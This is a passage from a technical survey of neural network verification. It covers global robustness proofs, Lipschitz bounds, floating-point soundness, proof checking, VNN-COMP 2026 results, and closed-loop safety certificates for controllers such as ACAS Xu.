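| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 |

Together they solved 319 of the 817 problems, or 39%. SABRE added 204 problems to RaVeN's total, while splitting individual ReLUs into on and off cases, as ordinary verifiers do, added at most 98. The exception was CIFAR-10, where splitting individual ReLUs solved 16 problems at the smallest radius and SABRE solved 5, though SABRE was ahead at the largest radius.

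The networks have far more than a few dozen units, but the guarantees for the image classifiers are global only in a limited sense. Each proof compares pairs of images inside a box around one seed image, in which each pixel can vary by 2 to 12 brightness steps. Like a local proof, it doesn't extend to a new photograph. The ACAS Xu problems use operating regions from the original benchmark, which are closer to what a global guarantee should cover.

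Even these small boxes leave many ReLUs undecided. In a separate experiment, the researchers changed how many inputs could vary. When an eighth of the inputs could vary, an average of 17 of 2,068 ReLUs were undecided, and SABRE solved 41 of 45 problems. When all of them could vary, 406 were undecided and SABRE solved 24.

SABRE is also incomplete. The network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) returns x, so its output never changes by more than r. But if x can have either sign, the sign of Δx only limits each ReLU's change to between zero and r in size, which gives a bound of 2r on the output change. To prove the true limit of r, a verifier has to split on the sign of x itself.

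Athavale and colleagues' tool, TwoSafe, also follows the differences, but it splits the inputs. For an input between 0 and 1 and r = 0.1, it writes the two runs as

x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b and x′ = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c,

where a, b and c each range from −1 to 1. The shared part moves both inputs together, and b and c move them apart by at most 0.1. These expressions produce every allowed pair and no others.

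When the bounds are too loose, TwoSafe halves the range of a, b or c. Cutting the range of x at 0.5 would be unsound, because neither half would contain the pair 0.49 and 0.51. Halving the range of a gives pieces from 0 to 0.55 and from 0.45 to 1, which overlap enough to include every such pair. Katz and colleagues had suggested dividing the domain into parts and checking them on separate machines. That works only if the parts overlap similarly, or if the user accepts a weaker bound for pairs that cross a border.

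The table gives the lowest confidence threshold that TwoSafe could prove for each network within two hours. The researchers tried values from 0.6 to 0.99.

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | Radius | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law students passing the bar exam | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Particle classifier for CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
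| Activity recognition from wearable sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Activity recognition from wearable sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

The previous tool for these definitions handled at most 15 ReLUs. The activity network is the most impressive case because its proof covers the whole normalised input range and took under three seconds for the asymmetric property at radius 0.001. Its developers trained it with a penalty on large weights, which probably helped. The ACAS Xu proof took nearly two hours at τ = 0.7 and covers only a restricted box, where the distance and the two speeds barely vary.

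The radii are tiny. A radius of 0.001 is 0.05% of the activity network's input range of −1 to 1, while the CIFAR-10 local certificates used radii of about 0.8% and 3%. At radius 0.01 and τ = 0.6, TwoSafe found a counterexample even to the symmetric property. A threshold of 0.99 requires a lead of about 4.6, and we can't tell from the verdicts alone how many sensor readings reach it.

### Lipschitz constants

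A Lipschitz constant K, which limits how fast the top class's lead over the runner-up can change as the input changes, gives a global guarantee with much less computation. Any input with a lead above Kr is robust at radius r, and the same K applies to all inputs and radii.

We can compute K layer by layer. A layer of weighted sums can stretch distances by at most a factor that depends only on its weights. If distance is the largest change in any coordinate, this factor is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one unit. For Euclidean distance, it is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which a short iterative calculation can estimate. A ReLU never increases distances, so multiplying the factors of the weighted layers gives a valid K for the whole network.

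The calculation never splits into cases and doesn't need a bounded domain, so it works for networks far beyond what two-copy queries can handle. The method is also simple enough that researchers have produced a machine-checked version.

The layer-by-layer bound can be loose, as the max network shows. Suppose distance is measured by the largest change in any coordinate. The weights entering the three hidden units are (1, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the first factor is 2. The output weights are 1, 1 and −1, so the second factor is 3, and the product is 6. For Euclidean distance the product is about 3.2. The true constant is 1 in both cases. At r = 0.1, with distance measured by the largest change, the layer-by-layer bound allows the output to change by 0.6, but the two-case proof above showed that it never changes by more than 0.1.

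The product is too large because it is calculated as if every layer stretched by its maximum at the same time and in the same direction. These errors multiply in deep networks. If the overestimate is a factor of 1.5 at each of ten layers, the final constant is 58 times too large, and few inputs will have a lead big enough to pass.

Training can make the Lipschitz bound less loose. Globally-robust networks compute their "abstain" score from the bound during training, which penalises the network whenever a loose bound makes it abstain on a training image. The resulting weights make the bound tighter, but they also restrict what the network can learn. For a network trained without this constraint, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a valid bound but often too loose to be useful. A two-copy query can find a better constant if the network is small enough, so the solver is most useful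 for small networks where a tight threshold matters.

### Monotonicity, equivalence and fairness

The same encoding can compare two runs for other purposes. The 2026 competition had two benchmarks of this kind, both based on the ACAS Xu networks, with an average limit of about 100 seconds per query. Ladner and colleagues report the following results, with proofs first and counterexamples second.

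| Tool | Monotonicity (50 queries) | Two networks with the same structure (50 queries) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 + 50 | 46 + 4 |
| PyRAT | 0 + 50 | 40 + 0 |
| Vibecheck | 0 + 50 | 34 + 4 |
| NNV | 0 + 50 | – |
| CORA | 0 + 47 | 28 + 4 |

All 50 monotonicity properties are false, which isn't surprising if training didn't enforce monotonicity. A piecewise-linear function of this kind is monotone in an input only if its slope has the right sign on every piece in the region. A single piece with the wrong slope makes the property false, even if the output dips by a negligible amount, so the results don't show that the networks give bad advice. The organisers had not received a description of the benchmark when they published, so it is unclear which inputs and scores the queries compare. Allowing a small tolerance, as in y ≤ y′ + 0.01, would make both a proof and a counterexample more informative.

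The benchmark also tests only how well tools find counterexamples. The NN4Sys benchmark is a better test of proofs, and it includes networks that estimate how many database records match a request, where a larger input should give a larger estimate. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 NN4Sys properties, while SuperSimple, which never splits, proved 26. Only some of the 194 concern monotonicity. A designer can also guarantee monotonicity without a verifier by allowing only non-negative weights on every path from the input to the output, but this limits what the network can represent.

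Equivalence queries compare two networks on the same input. Because the inputs are identical, the differences inside the networks stay small if their weights are similar. Athavale and colleagues illustrate this by comparing a tiny network with an exact copy of itself. Bounding each run separately allows the outputs to differ by up to 1, but tracking the difference through the layers gives exactly 0. Earlier verifiers have tracked differences in this way to compare networks with pruned versions, or with versions that replace the activation functions with polynomials so that they can run on encrypted data.

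The 46 proofs in the competition suggest that such comparisons are practical for networks with 300 ReLUs. The four counterexamples are equally useful to someone planning to replace one network with another, because each is an input on which the two disagree by more than the query allows. It is unclear how much disagreement the queries allow, again for lack of a description, so the proofs don't necessarily mean that the networks always give the same advice.

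*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a similar comparison to circuits, which are small parts of a network that explain some of its behaviour. It stacks the full network on a copy in which every unit outside the circuit has a constant value, and gives both the same input. A verifier can then prove that the scores of the circuit and the full network stay within a given distance throughout a region of inputs. Testing sample inputs could not rule out a large disagreement elsewhere in the region.

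Fairness queries compare two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute such as gender. The boundary argument doesn't rule this property out, because the two applicants have the same income and job, and gender takes separate values with nothing between them. A network that ignores gender passes. But the property is strict. Suppose a lender accepts applicants when

0.7·income + 0.001·gender ≥ 0.5,

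with gender recorded as 0 or 1 and income scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Gender hardly matters, yet it decides the outcome for anyone whose income puts the first term between 0.499 and 0.5. A verifier would correctly report a counterexample, but the verdict would be the same if gender decided half of all applications. The violation rate, or a bound on how far gender can move the score, says more about how serious the problem is.

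None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe tests fairness, although NNV's developers have published an extension for certifying it. Some definitions of fairness go further and require the same decision for applicants who are merely similar, for example with incomes that differ by less than 1%. The boundary argument applies to these definitions too, so even a simple rule such as "accept anyone who earns at least 30,000" fails. Verifying this kind of fairness requires either limiting how much the score can differ between similar applicants or exempting those close to the threshold.

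## Checking that a verdict is true of the deployed network

The proofs described so far apply to networks that compute with exact real numbers. A deployed network rounds the result of almost every operation, so it computes a slightly different function. For example, in the 32-bit floating-point arithmetic common in neural networks, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0.

### How rounding breaks a proved property

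*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) describes the floating-point format. A 32-bit number has 8 bits for its exponent and 23 for its digits, while a 64-bit number has 11 and 52. An implied leading 1 gives the 32-bit format 24 binary digits, enough to represent every whole number up to 16,777,216. Around 100,000,000, it can represent only every eighth whole number, so 100,000,001 becomes 100,000,000. Neither format can represent 0.1 or 0.2 exactly.

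The order of operations matters too. (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1, although in exact arithmetic it is the same sum.

A proven property can also fail on much smaller numbers. In exact arithmetic, the network that computes the larger of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, provably never returns less than x₁. Take x₁ = 1 − 2⁻²⁴ and x₂ = 2⁻²⁵, or about 0.99999994 and 0.00000003, both of which the 32-bit format represents exactly. The difference x₁ − x₂ falls halfway between two 32-bit numbers, and the standard rule rounds it down to 1 − 2⁻²³. Adding x₂ back gives another halfway case, which also rounds down. The network returns about 0.99999988, which is less than x₁, so the property is false for the 32-bit network. In 64-bit arithmetic, the same input gives exactly x₁.

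*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives a similar example for a single activation function. SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases in exact arithmetic, but it can decrease in 32-bit arithmetic. At x = 16,777,216, adding 1 leaves the denominator at 16,777,216 after rounding, so the function returns exactly 1. At the next 32-bit number, 16,777,218, the denominator rounds up and the result drops to about 0.9999999.

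These errors are tiny, and most are harmless. However, *TAO* (2025), which presents a method for checking that someone ran a network correctly, notes that real-number proofs can certify networks that fail in standard floating-point arithmetic. Some demonstrations of this problem use networks that researchers designed to mislead verifiers, so they don't show how often ordinary training produces such a network. Such demonstrations matter most to someone who gets a network and its certificate from an untrusted supplier.

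### One network, several outputs

The same network file can give different outputs on different machines, or even on two runs on one machine. *TAO* lists three causes:

- A graphics processor splits a long sum into parts and then combines the partial sums. Different splits round differently.
- Some software merges several operations into one and skips the rounding in between. With three decimal digits, 1.23 × 4.56 rounds to 5.61, and subtracting 5.60 leaves 0.01. A merged operation rounds only at the end and gives 0.0088.
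- The order in which parallel tasks finish can vary from run to run.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* points out that the common file formats for networks hide most implementation details, including number types and numerical optimisations. One alternative to verifying the file is to verify the program that runs the network. General software verifiers can do this in principle, but they have had mixed results on neural network code.

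Another response is to make the outputs reproducible, for example with libraries that always add in the same order. *TAO* reports that this slows computation considerably and takes substantial engineering work. Its method instead allows small differences, within a tolerance set for each type of operation.

A proof can also cover every order of addition by allowing for the worst rounding error. When a unit adds n products in any order in 32-bit arithmetic, the error is at most about n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of the products' absolute values, provided no number leaves the format's range. For a unit that reads all 3,072 values of a small colour photograph, the bound is about 0.02% of that sum. If the machine kept its running total in 16-bit half precision, the bound would be 150%, which is too loose to be useful.

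Later layers can enlarge the errors of earlier ones and add their own, so the worst-case bound for a deep network can be far larger than any error that occurs in practice. If the bound e on the total error is still small enough, we can show that the deployed output never exceeds 1.5 by proving that the exact output never exceeds 1.5 − e. This works only for properties that hold with some margin. The max network's output can equal x₁ exactly, so we cannot show this way that the deployed output never falls below x₁, but we can show that it never falls below x₁ − 0.001.

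### Verifiers round as well

A verifier also rounds the numbers it computes. α,β-CROWN, for instance, computes its bounds in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. If the true upper bound on an output is 1.00000001 and the verifier rounds it to 1, it may report a proof that the output never exceeds 1 when it can.

The usual protection is outward rounding, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up so the exact value stays between them. PyRAT's developers say it is sound for floating-point arithmetic on CPUs, but they don't make the same claim for GPUs. According to Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT's competition entry ran on a machine with a GPU, so some of its competition proofs may lack this protection.

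A verifier that uses outward rounding can bound the exact network correctly and still be wrong about the deployed one, because the deployed program may perform the operations in a different order. For example, a verifier that evaluates (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 with outward rounding gets exactly 1, which is correct in real arithmetic. If the deployed program adds the 1 first, it gets 0, which lies outside the verifier's bounds. To cover the deployed network, the verifier has to follow the same order of operations at the same precision, or widen its bounds to cover every order the machine might use. Anyone who relies on a claim of "floating-point soundness" should check which of the two networks it covers.

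### When is a counterexample valid?

Rounding affects counterexamples too. Wu (2025) told participants in the 2025 competition, in the message *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, that some inputs broke the property on one machine but not on another. The organisers decided to publish two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one with a small tolerance.

Earlier competitions had allowed a counterexample to miss the written constraints by a small amount. Ladner and colleagues explain that this is a problem because it changes the question. The max network's output never exceeds 1 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so the query y > 1 is unsat. If the rules let inputs fall outside that range by up to 0.0001, the input (1.00005, 0) gives an output above 1, and the query becomes sat. One tool could then prove the original property while another reported this counterexample, and the judges would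 have to accept both answers.

In 2026 the organisers ran every submitted input through a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, on an ordinary processor. The input had to satisfy its constraints exactly. What happened next depended on the output:

| Output of the reference run | Tool that reported sat | Tools that reported unsat |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the failure condition exactly | full points | penalty |
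| Misses it by at most 0.0001 | full points | no penalty |
| Misses it by more | penalty | no penalty |

For the query y > 1, a tool could submit (1, 1), where the output is exactly 1, and earn full points for refuting a true property. A tool that proved the property would also earn full points. The organisers accept this because requiring an exact check seems worse. An exact check can reject a genuine counterexample close to the boundary only because the reference program adds in a different order. They also acknowledge that the reference program rounds, so the rule makes verdicts on borderline cases reproducible but still dependent on the software.

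The organisers accepted contradictory verdicts on at least one query in the cruise-control benchmark, so it probably contains a borderline case, although the published totals don't identify it. Each verdict could be right by its own standard, because the exact network may satisfy the property while its output comes within 0.0001 of violating it. An engineer who depends on that property should ask for a proof with a margin larger than 0.0001.

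### How often verifiers are wrong

Ladner and colleagues also count the penalties in the main track of the 2026 competition. They list them under "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample, so the count combines false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples.

| Tool | Penalties | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
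| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on Dist Shift, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

A bad counterexample wastes an engineer's time, but anyone can expose it by running the network. A false proof is more serious because it may go unnoticed until the system fails.

Agate received 955 penalties, which its developer attributes to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. ACT's three errors on ACAS Xu were also false alarms, because other tools proved those properties. NeuralSAT's 86 penalties on SafeNLP, a set of 1,080 queries about networks that classify sentences, are harder to interpret. Two tools settled all the queries, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. NeuralSAT received credit for 390 proofs, which leaves only 28 other true properties, so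 at least 58 of its penalties must concern false properties. In each of those cases it either claimed a proof or submitted an input that failed the check, and the totals don't show which.

A low count is only weak evidence of soundness. The organisers can penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, which is least likely on the hardest queries. Two benchmarks therefore use queries whose answers are known in advance. One is SAT ReLU, whose proposer knows which formulas have a solution. Its properties have no margin, because a solution makes the first output exactly 1 and the query requires at least 1. This makes the benchmark a severe test of rounding, which may partly explain why SuperSimple did badly on it.

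The other is SoundnessBench, in which Zhou and colleagues planted hidden counterexamples. Kaulen and colleagues explain that every property in the 2025 competition's version was false, so any reported proof probably meant a bug. A verifier that never claimed a proof would have passed that test.

The 2026 version has 60 queries about two networks and appears to also include true properties, since five tools each received credit for 14 proofs. Vibecheck settled 53 queries without a penalty. α,β-CROWN settled 59 but received a penalty on the last one, and so lost first place on a benchmark its own team had proposed. NeuralSAT settled 27 and received eight penalties. PyRAT and CORA received no penalties, but PyRAT found only seven counterexamples and CORA found none. They avoided false claims mostly by leaving queries open, which is what a sound verifier should do when it can't find an answer.

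Developers can also look for bugs in a verifier without knowing the correct verdicts. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the network's internal values stay within the bounds the verifier computed. A value outside its bounds reveals an error in the method or the rounding. Passing the check doesn't prove that the verifier is correct, and ACT still received ten penalties.

### Proofs that another program can check

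A verifier that reports sat has to produce a counterexample. It could also be required to support an unsat result with evidence that a much simpler program could check. Such evidence always exists for linear constraints.

Write the constraints as A·x ≤ b, with one inequality per row. Farkas' lemma, a result in linear algebra, states that they have no solution exactly when there are multipliers λ₁, …, λₘ, none of them negative, for which

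λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0.

Multiplying each inequality by a suitable non-negative number and adding the results cancels every variable and leaves an impossible statement, such as 0 ≤ −0.1.

Take the query y ≥ 1.1 for the max network on the unit square. As before, the network reduces to y = h + x₂, where h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). In the branch where the ReLU is on, the relevant constraints are

```
−y           ≤ −1.1    the failure, y ≥ 1.1
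y − h − x₂   ≤  0      from y = h + x₂
h − x₁ + x₂  ≤  0      from h = x₁ − x₂
x₁           ≤  1      the input region
```

The first three add up to −x₁ ≤ −1.1, which means x₁ ≥ 1.1. Adding x₁ ≤ 1 gives 0 ≤ −0.1. The evidence for this branch is therefore four multipliers, all equal to 1. In the branch where the ReLU is off, h ≤ 0 replaces the third line and x₂ ≤ 1 replaces the fourth, and the same multipliers work. (For the original query, y > 1, the sum is 0 < 0, which is just as impossible.)

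A checker has to confirm that the two branches cover every case, that each line comes from the query, and that the sum is correct. The solver can find the multipliers by any method, including rounding, guessing or using a graphics processor, because the checker rejects any proof that contains a mistake.

### Marabou's proofs and their checkers

In 2022 Omri Isac, Clark Barrett, Min Zhang and Guy Katz added proof production to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Marabou records its search as a tree in which each fork splits a ReLU into its on and off cases, and each branch ends in a set of multipliers. The tree must also include a justification for any tighter bounds that the solver derived from a ReLU.

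Marabou uses a version of the lemma that copes with rounded multipliers. It stores multipliers only for the network's equations, and the checker uses the bounds on the variables to finish the argument. In the "on" branch above, adding y − h − x₂ = 0 and h − x₁ + x₂ = 0 gives y − x₁ = 0. That is impossible when y is at least 1.1 and x₁ is at most 1. Suppose rounding had turned the second multiplier into 0.9999. The sum would then be

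y − 0.0001h − 0.0001x₂ − 0.9999x₁ = 0.

The variables no longer cancel exactly, but the left side is still at least 1.1 − 0.0001 − 0.0001 − 0.9999 = 0.0999, so it cannot be zero. The proof still holds despite the error because the property has a margin.

The four researchers reported that proof production succeeded in almost all cases on the ACAS Xu networks and slowed Marabou only slightly. But the proofs can be large. Reluplex needed about 37,000 splits per network for property 1, and a tree with that many splits would take about 90 megabytes if every end point stored one multiplier for each of the network's 305 weighted sums.

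Their checker raised the same doubts, because it was a C++ program that might contain bugs and it used floating-point numbers. In 2025 Remi Desmartin and colleagues published a replacement written in Imandra, which is a programming language and theorem prover. The new checker calculates with exact numbers, and the researchers used Imandra to prove that it accepts a proof only if the query is unsat. Exact arithmetic is slower, but a user now has to trust only Imandra and the translation of the network into constraints, instead of all of Marabou.

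The fastest verifiers rely on bound propagation rather than simplex, so they don't produce these multipliers as a by-product. In principle, the slopes and multipliers that α,β-CROWN finds by gradient ascent could serve a similar purpose, because they also define a weighted sum of valid inequalities that a checker could recompute exactly. But the checker would have to do this for every case and for every bound inside the network, and a large query can have many of both.

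The 2026 competition did not require proofs of unsat verdicts. Ladner and colleagues call such a requirement a longer-term goal and point to growing research on proof generation, including work by NeuralSAT's developers. Requiring proofs would settle doubts that the current rules can't, such as those about ACT's 200 unsat verdicts on vision transformers.

### A verified certifier that still assumes real numbers

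Developers can verify the certifying program once instead of checking each proof. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025) does this for certificates based on a Lipschitz constant K, which limits how fast the top class's lead can change as the input changes. The certifier is written in Dafny, a language with an automatic prover that checks that code meets the programmer's specification.

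The work also shows why such a check is worthwhile. Earlier certifiers used power iteration, which repeatedly applies a layer's weights to a trial vector, to estimate how far the layer can stretch a Euclidean distance. The estimate approaches the true factor from below, so if the program stops too soon, K is too small and the program may certify inputs that are not robust. The verified certifier uses a bound that is never too small.

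Its guarantee still assumes that the network computes with real numbers. The prover has checked the code that calculates K and compares it with the lead, but the network rounds its arithmetic when it computes the lead. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses this gap.

A margin can close the gap between the verified network and the deployed one if someone can bound the rounding error. Suppose rounding changes the lead by at most e at any input. To be robust at radius r, the deployed network needs a lead above Kr + 2e rather than Kr, because rounding may have raised the lead at the original input and may lower it at the altered one. With K = 1, r = 0.1 and e = 0.001, the threshold rises only from 0.1 to 0.102. The bound e must hold for every input on the hardware in use, so anyone who moves the network to a new processor or a lower precision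 has to recalculate it.

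## From a certified network to a safe system

Even a correct proof about the deployed network usually covers only a single run. A network that steers a car or an aircraft runs repeatedly, and each output changes its next input. A property of one run is called open-loop, and a property of the network together with the system it controls is closed-loop. Bollig notes that closed-loop requirements are particularly hard to verify because they mix arithmetic with time. One example is that whenever a value reaches a critical threshold, the value must soon fall back below it.

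### Safe outputs, unsafe vehicle

Suppose a vehicle must stay within 1 metre of the centre of its lane. Let x be its distance from the centre and v its sideways speed in metres per step. At each step the controller chooses a change of speed u, and the next position and speed are

x′ = x + v, v′ = v + u.

The controller is a network with two ReLUs, u = 0.1·ReLU(−x) − 0.1·ReLU(x), which equals −0.1x. A verifier can easily prove that, for every position x between −1 and 1, the output stays between −0.1 and 0.1 and never pushes the vehicle away from the centre.

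If the vehicle starts at x = 0.5 with no sideways speed, it drifts back across the centre, reaches −0.82 at step 11, then swings the other way and is outside the lane at 1.11 by step 19. Each swing is about 1.6 times as wide as the one before. The controller ignores speed, so it keeps pushing towards the centre even when the vehicle is already moving there too fast. Both proved properties remain true up to the moment the vehicle leaves the lane.

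A verifier could find this fault by chaining 19 copies of the network through the equations of motion. But for a controller without the fault, the same query would prove safety for only 19 steps.

### ACAS Xu in closed loop

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, put the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks into such a loop. In their model, both aircraft keep a constant speed and the sensors are perfect. The intruder flies straight, and the aircraft with the networks (the ownship) turns at exactly 1.5 or 3 degrees per second as soon as it gets the advice. An encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, and counts as a collision if they come within 500 feet at the same altitude.

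Bak and Tran searched backwards from the collisions. They divided all collision states into 1,267,200 small sets and computed which states could have led to each set one second earlier, two seconds earlier and so on, given the networks' advice. If such a chain goes back beyond 60,760 feet, a complete encounter ends in a collision. They also rounded the aircraft's position, speed and heading to a grid before passing them to the networks, so they only had to run the networks on grid points and needed no solver.

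Within a minute the search found collisions in the rounded system. Replaying them without the rounding showed that the original networks collide too.

| Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The networks advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the ownship was too slow |
| 114 | 1,100 | The ownship was already clear of the intruder's path, and the advice turned it back |
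| 964 | 1,198 | The advice kept the ownship turning right for the last few seconds while the altitudes converged |
| 111 | 390 | The advice flipped from weak left to strong right when the angle to the intruder jumped from −180° to 180° |

The collision at 114 ft/s is the most worrying because it would not have happened without the networks. The networks may have contributed less to the one at 140 ft/s, and Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might prevent it.

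Encounters that end in collision are rare. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions per 1.5 million simulated random encounters at equal altitude. In 150 million runs, no collision involved an ownship faster than 452 ft/s, but the backward search found one at 882 ft/s.

None of this contradicts the properties that verifiers have proved of the same networks. One of them, Property 3, is a reasonable check against absurd advice but a weak argument for safety. It requires a turn when an intruder is straight ahead, approaching, and between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away. At the speeds it covers, the aircraft close at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cross that 300-foot band in at most about 0.15 seconds. The networks give advice once a second, so in most such encounters they never make a decision inside the band. If the altitudes are equal, it's also too late by then for any turn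 to keep the aircraft 500 feet apart.

Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, and the proof took 32 minutes. However, the model checks for collisions only once a second, and two fast aircraft can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks. The proof also does not cover the original networks. An operator could make it apply to the deployed system by including the rounding, but the networks would then behave like a large lookup table, which is what they were meant to replace.

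These results concern an early prototype, not the finished ACAS Xu. Much of the later work uses smaller stand-ins, including HCAS for horizontal advice and VCAS for vertical advice, which *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes as open-source proofs of concept inspired by early prototypes. For vertical advice, *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* proves safety over unlimited time in some scenarios and lists every region of counterexamples in others. It checks the network against rules already proved safe, as in its cruise-control example.

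### Computing every reachable state

Other tools work forwards from a set of possible starting states. They compute a set that contains every state the system can be in after one step, and repeat. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for that many steps. Ladner and colleagues list CORA and NNV among the tools that can do this for networks in a loop.

It is hard to keep the sets tight. With a better lane controller, u = −0.1x − 0.7v, which also damps the sideways speed, every run settles at the centre. If the vehicle starts at rest between 0.4 and 0.6, its true position after three steps lies between 0.308 and 0.462. A tool that stores only separate ranges for x and v computes 0.262 to 0.508, because it does not record that the vehicles farthest out are also moving back fastest. The error feeds into the next step, and from then on the ranges widen by about 12%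 per step. At step 22 they extend beyond the lane, although the vehicle's true position is by then within about a centimetre of the centre.

Zonotopes and star sets avoid this, and in this example they are exact. With a larger network, the tool must also split on undecided ReLUs at each step, or relax them and accept some error, so the computation or the error grows with time. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* reports that such proofs cover seconds rather than minutes or hours, which is of little use for a car whose trips have no fixed length. Sometimes the set at one step lies entirely inside the set from an earlier step. The system can then never leave the sets already checked, so the proof holds for all time.

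### Finding a certificate

The alternative is to look for a region that the system never leaves once inside. This reduces safety over unlimited time to a question about one step. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, describe the region by a function V of the state s, which is negative or zero inside it. Let f(s) be the next state under the controller, and let h(s) ≤ 0 mean that the state itself is acceptable. Then two conditions must hold for every s:

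V(s) ≤ 0 ⇒ h(s) ≤ 0

V(s) ≤ 0 ⇒ V(f(s)) ≤ 0

The upper condition ensures that every state in the region is acceptable, and the lower one keeps the system in the region. By induction, a system that starts in the region stays safe forever.

For the lane controller, h is |x| − 1, and a suitable certificate is

V = max(|x|, |x + 2v|) − 1.

To check it, write w for x + 2v. The equations of motion give x′ = ½x + ½w and w′ = 0.8w. If x and w both lie between −1 and 1, so do x′ and w′, and the vehicle never leaves the lane.

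A function of this kind is also called a barrier function. In the usual formulation B must satisfy three conditions:

- B(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state;
- B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state;
- B(s) ≤ 0 ⇒ B(f(s)) ≤ 0.

For systems that change continuously there is no next step, so a limit on B's rate of change replaces the last condition.

A Lyapunov function proves more, namely that the system settles at a target state, here 0. It must satisfy

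V(0) = 0, and V(s) > 0 and V(f(s)) < V(s) for every other s in the region.

The region is usually the set where V is below some level c. For the lane controller, V = max(|x|, 2|x + 2v|) works and shrinks by at least 20% at every step. But with c = 1, the region is half as large as the one from the barrier function.

If V, the controller and the equations of motion are all piecewise linear, each condition becomes an ordinary query, such as "find a state with V(s) ≤ 0 and V(f(s)) > 0". The input region is the whole state space, which must be a bounded box that contains the certified region. Mixed-integer solvers don't handle strict inequalities well, so Yang and colleagues use V(f(s)) ≥ 0 instead. For the lane controller, that query returns a false alarm at x = 1 and v = 0, where V is 0 before and after the step. They report that such false alarms are rare and that shrinking the region slightly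 usually removes them.

Finding V is harder than checking it. Yang and colleagues train a network to approximate the largest value of h that the system will ever reach from each state. They then search for states that break the conditions, retrain on them, and call the solver once the search finds no more. Retraining tends to shrink the region, sometimes until it is empty. An empty region satisfies both conditions, so a proof alone doesn't show that the certificate is useful. They therefore add a training term to encourage the region to include acceptable states from which the system enters it in one step.

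A certificate can also protect a system that runs an unverified controller. Before each action, the system checks whether the next state would lie in the certified region. If not, it switches to the controller that the certificate covers.

### Certificates in the 2026 competition

Yang and colleagues supplied the cersyve benchmark, which tests both of their conditions at once. Its networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six state variables, and include the controller and the equations of motion. Three tools (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Vibecheck) settled all 12 queries, proving 6 and refuting 6. The time limits for the 12 queries totaled about 18 minutes. SuperSimple also found 6 counterexamples but produced no proofs.

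The even split is probably by design. Ladner and colleagues explain that each control task includes one certificate from before retraining and one from after, and that the earlier one usually fails. But the published totals don't show which queries were proved.

In the LSNC-ReLU benchmark, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 68 properties about the Lyapunov stability of a 2D quadrotor (a drone that moves in a vertical plane) and refuted 12. Each property covers a random ring of states, c₁ < V(s) < c₂, where V is the Lyapunov function. All 80 rings belong to the same network, and a stability proof for all states below a level c requires every ring below c to be free of counterexamples. If one of the 12 counterexamples lies at a low level, the certified region cannot extend past that level, however many rings farther out are proved.

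The quadrotor in these queries is a small ReLU network trained to imitate the real equations of motion. The six cersyve proofs may also apply only to a learned approximation. Yang and colleagues assume piecewise-linear motion and mention training a "dynamics network", although some of their tasks are nonlinear.

### What the proof takes on trust

The first assumption in a closed-loop proof is that the equations of motion are correct. A small error in them is harmless if the certificate has enough margin. Suppose the real position and speed of the lane vehicle can each differ from the prediction by up to e at every step. The Lyapunov function then satisfies V(f(s)) ≤ 0.8V(s) + 6e, so it keeps falling as long as it exceeds 30e. With an error of 1 millimetre, the vehicle still ends up within about 3 centimetres of the centre. The barrier function has no such margin. At x = 1 and v = 0, the predicted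 next position is exactly 1, so any outward error takes the vehicle out of the lane.

Sensor errors can be handled the same way if they have a known limit. Misreading x and v by up to e changes the controller's output by at most 0.8e, which can be added to the error in the motion. Camera errors are much harder to bound. In the LinearizeNN benchmark, a second network simulates the taxiing aircraft's camera, so the proofs cover only the pictures that this network can generate. Glare or a dirty lens can make a real camera produce pictures that the network may never generate.

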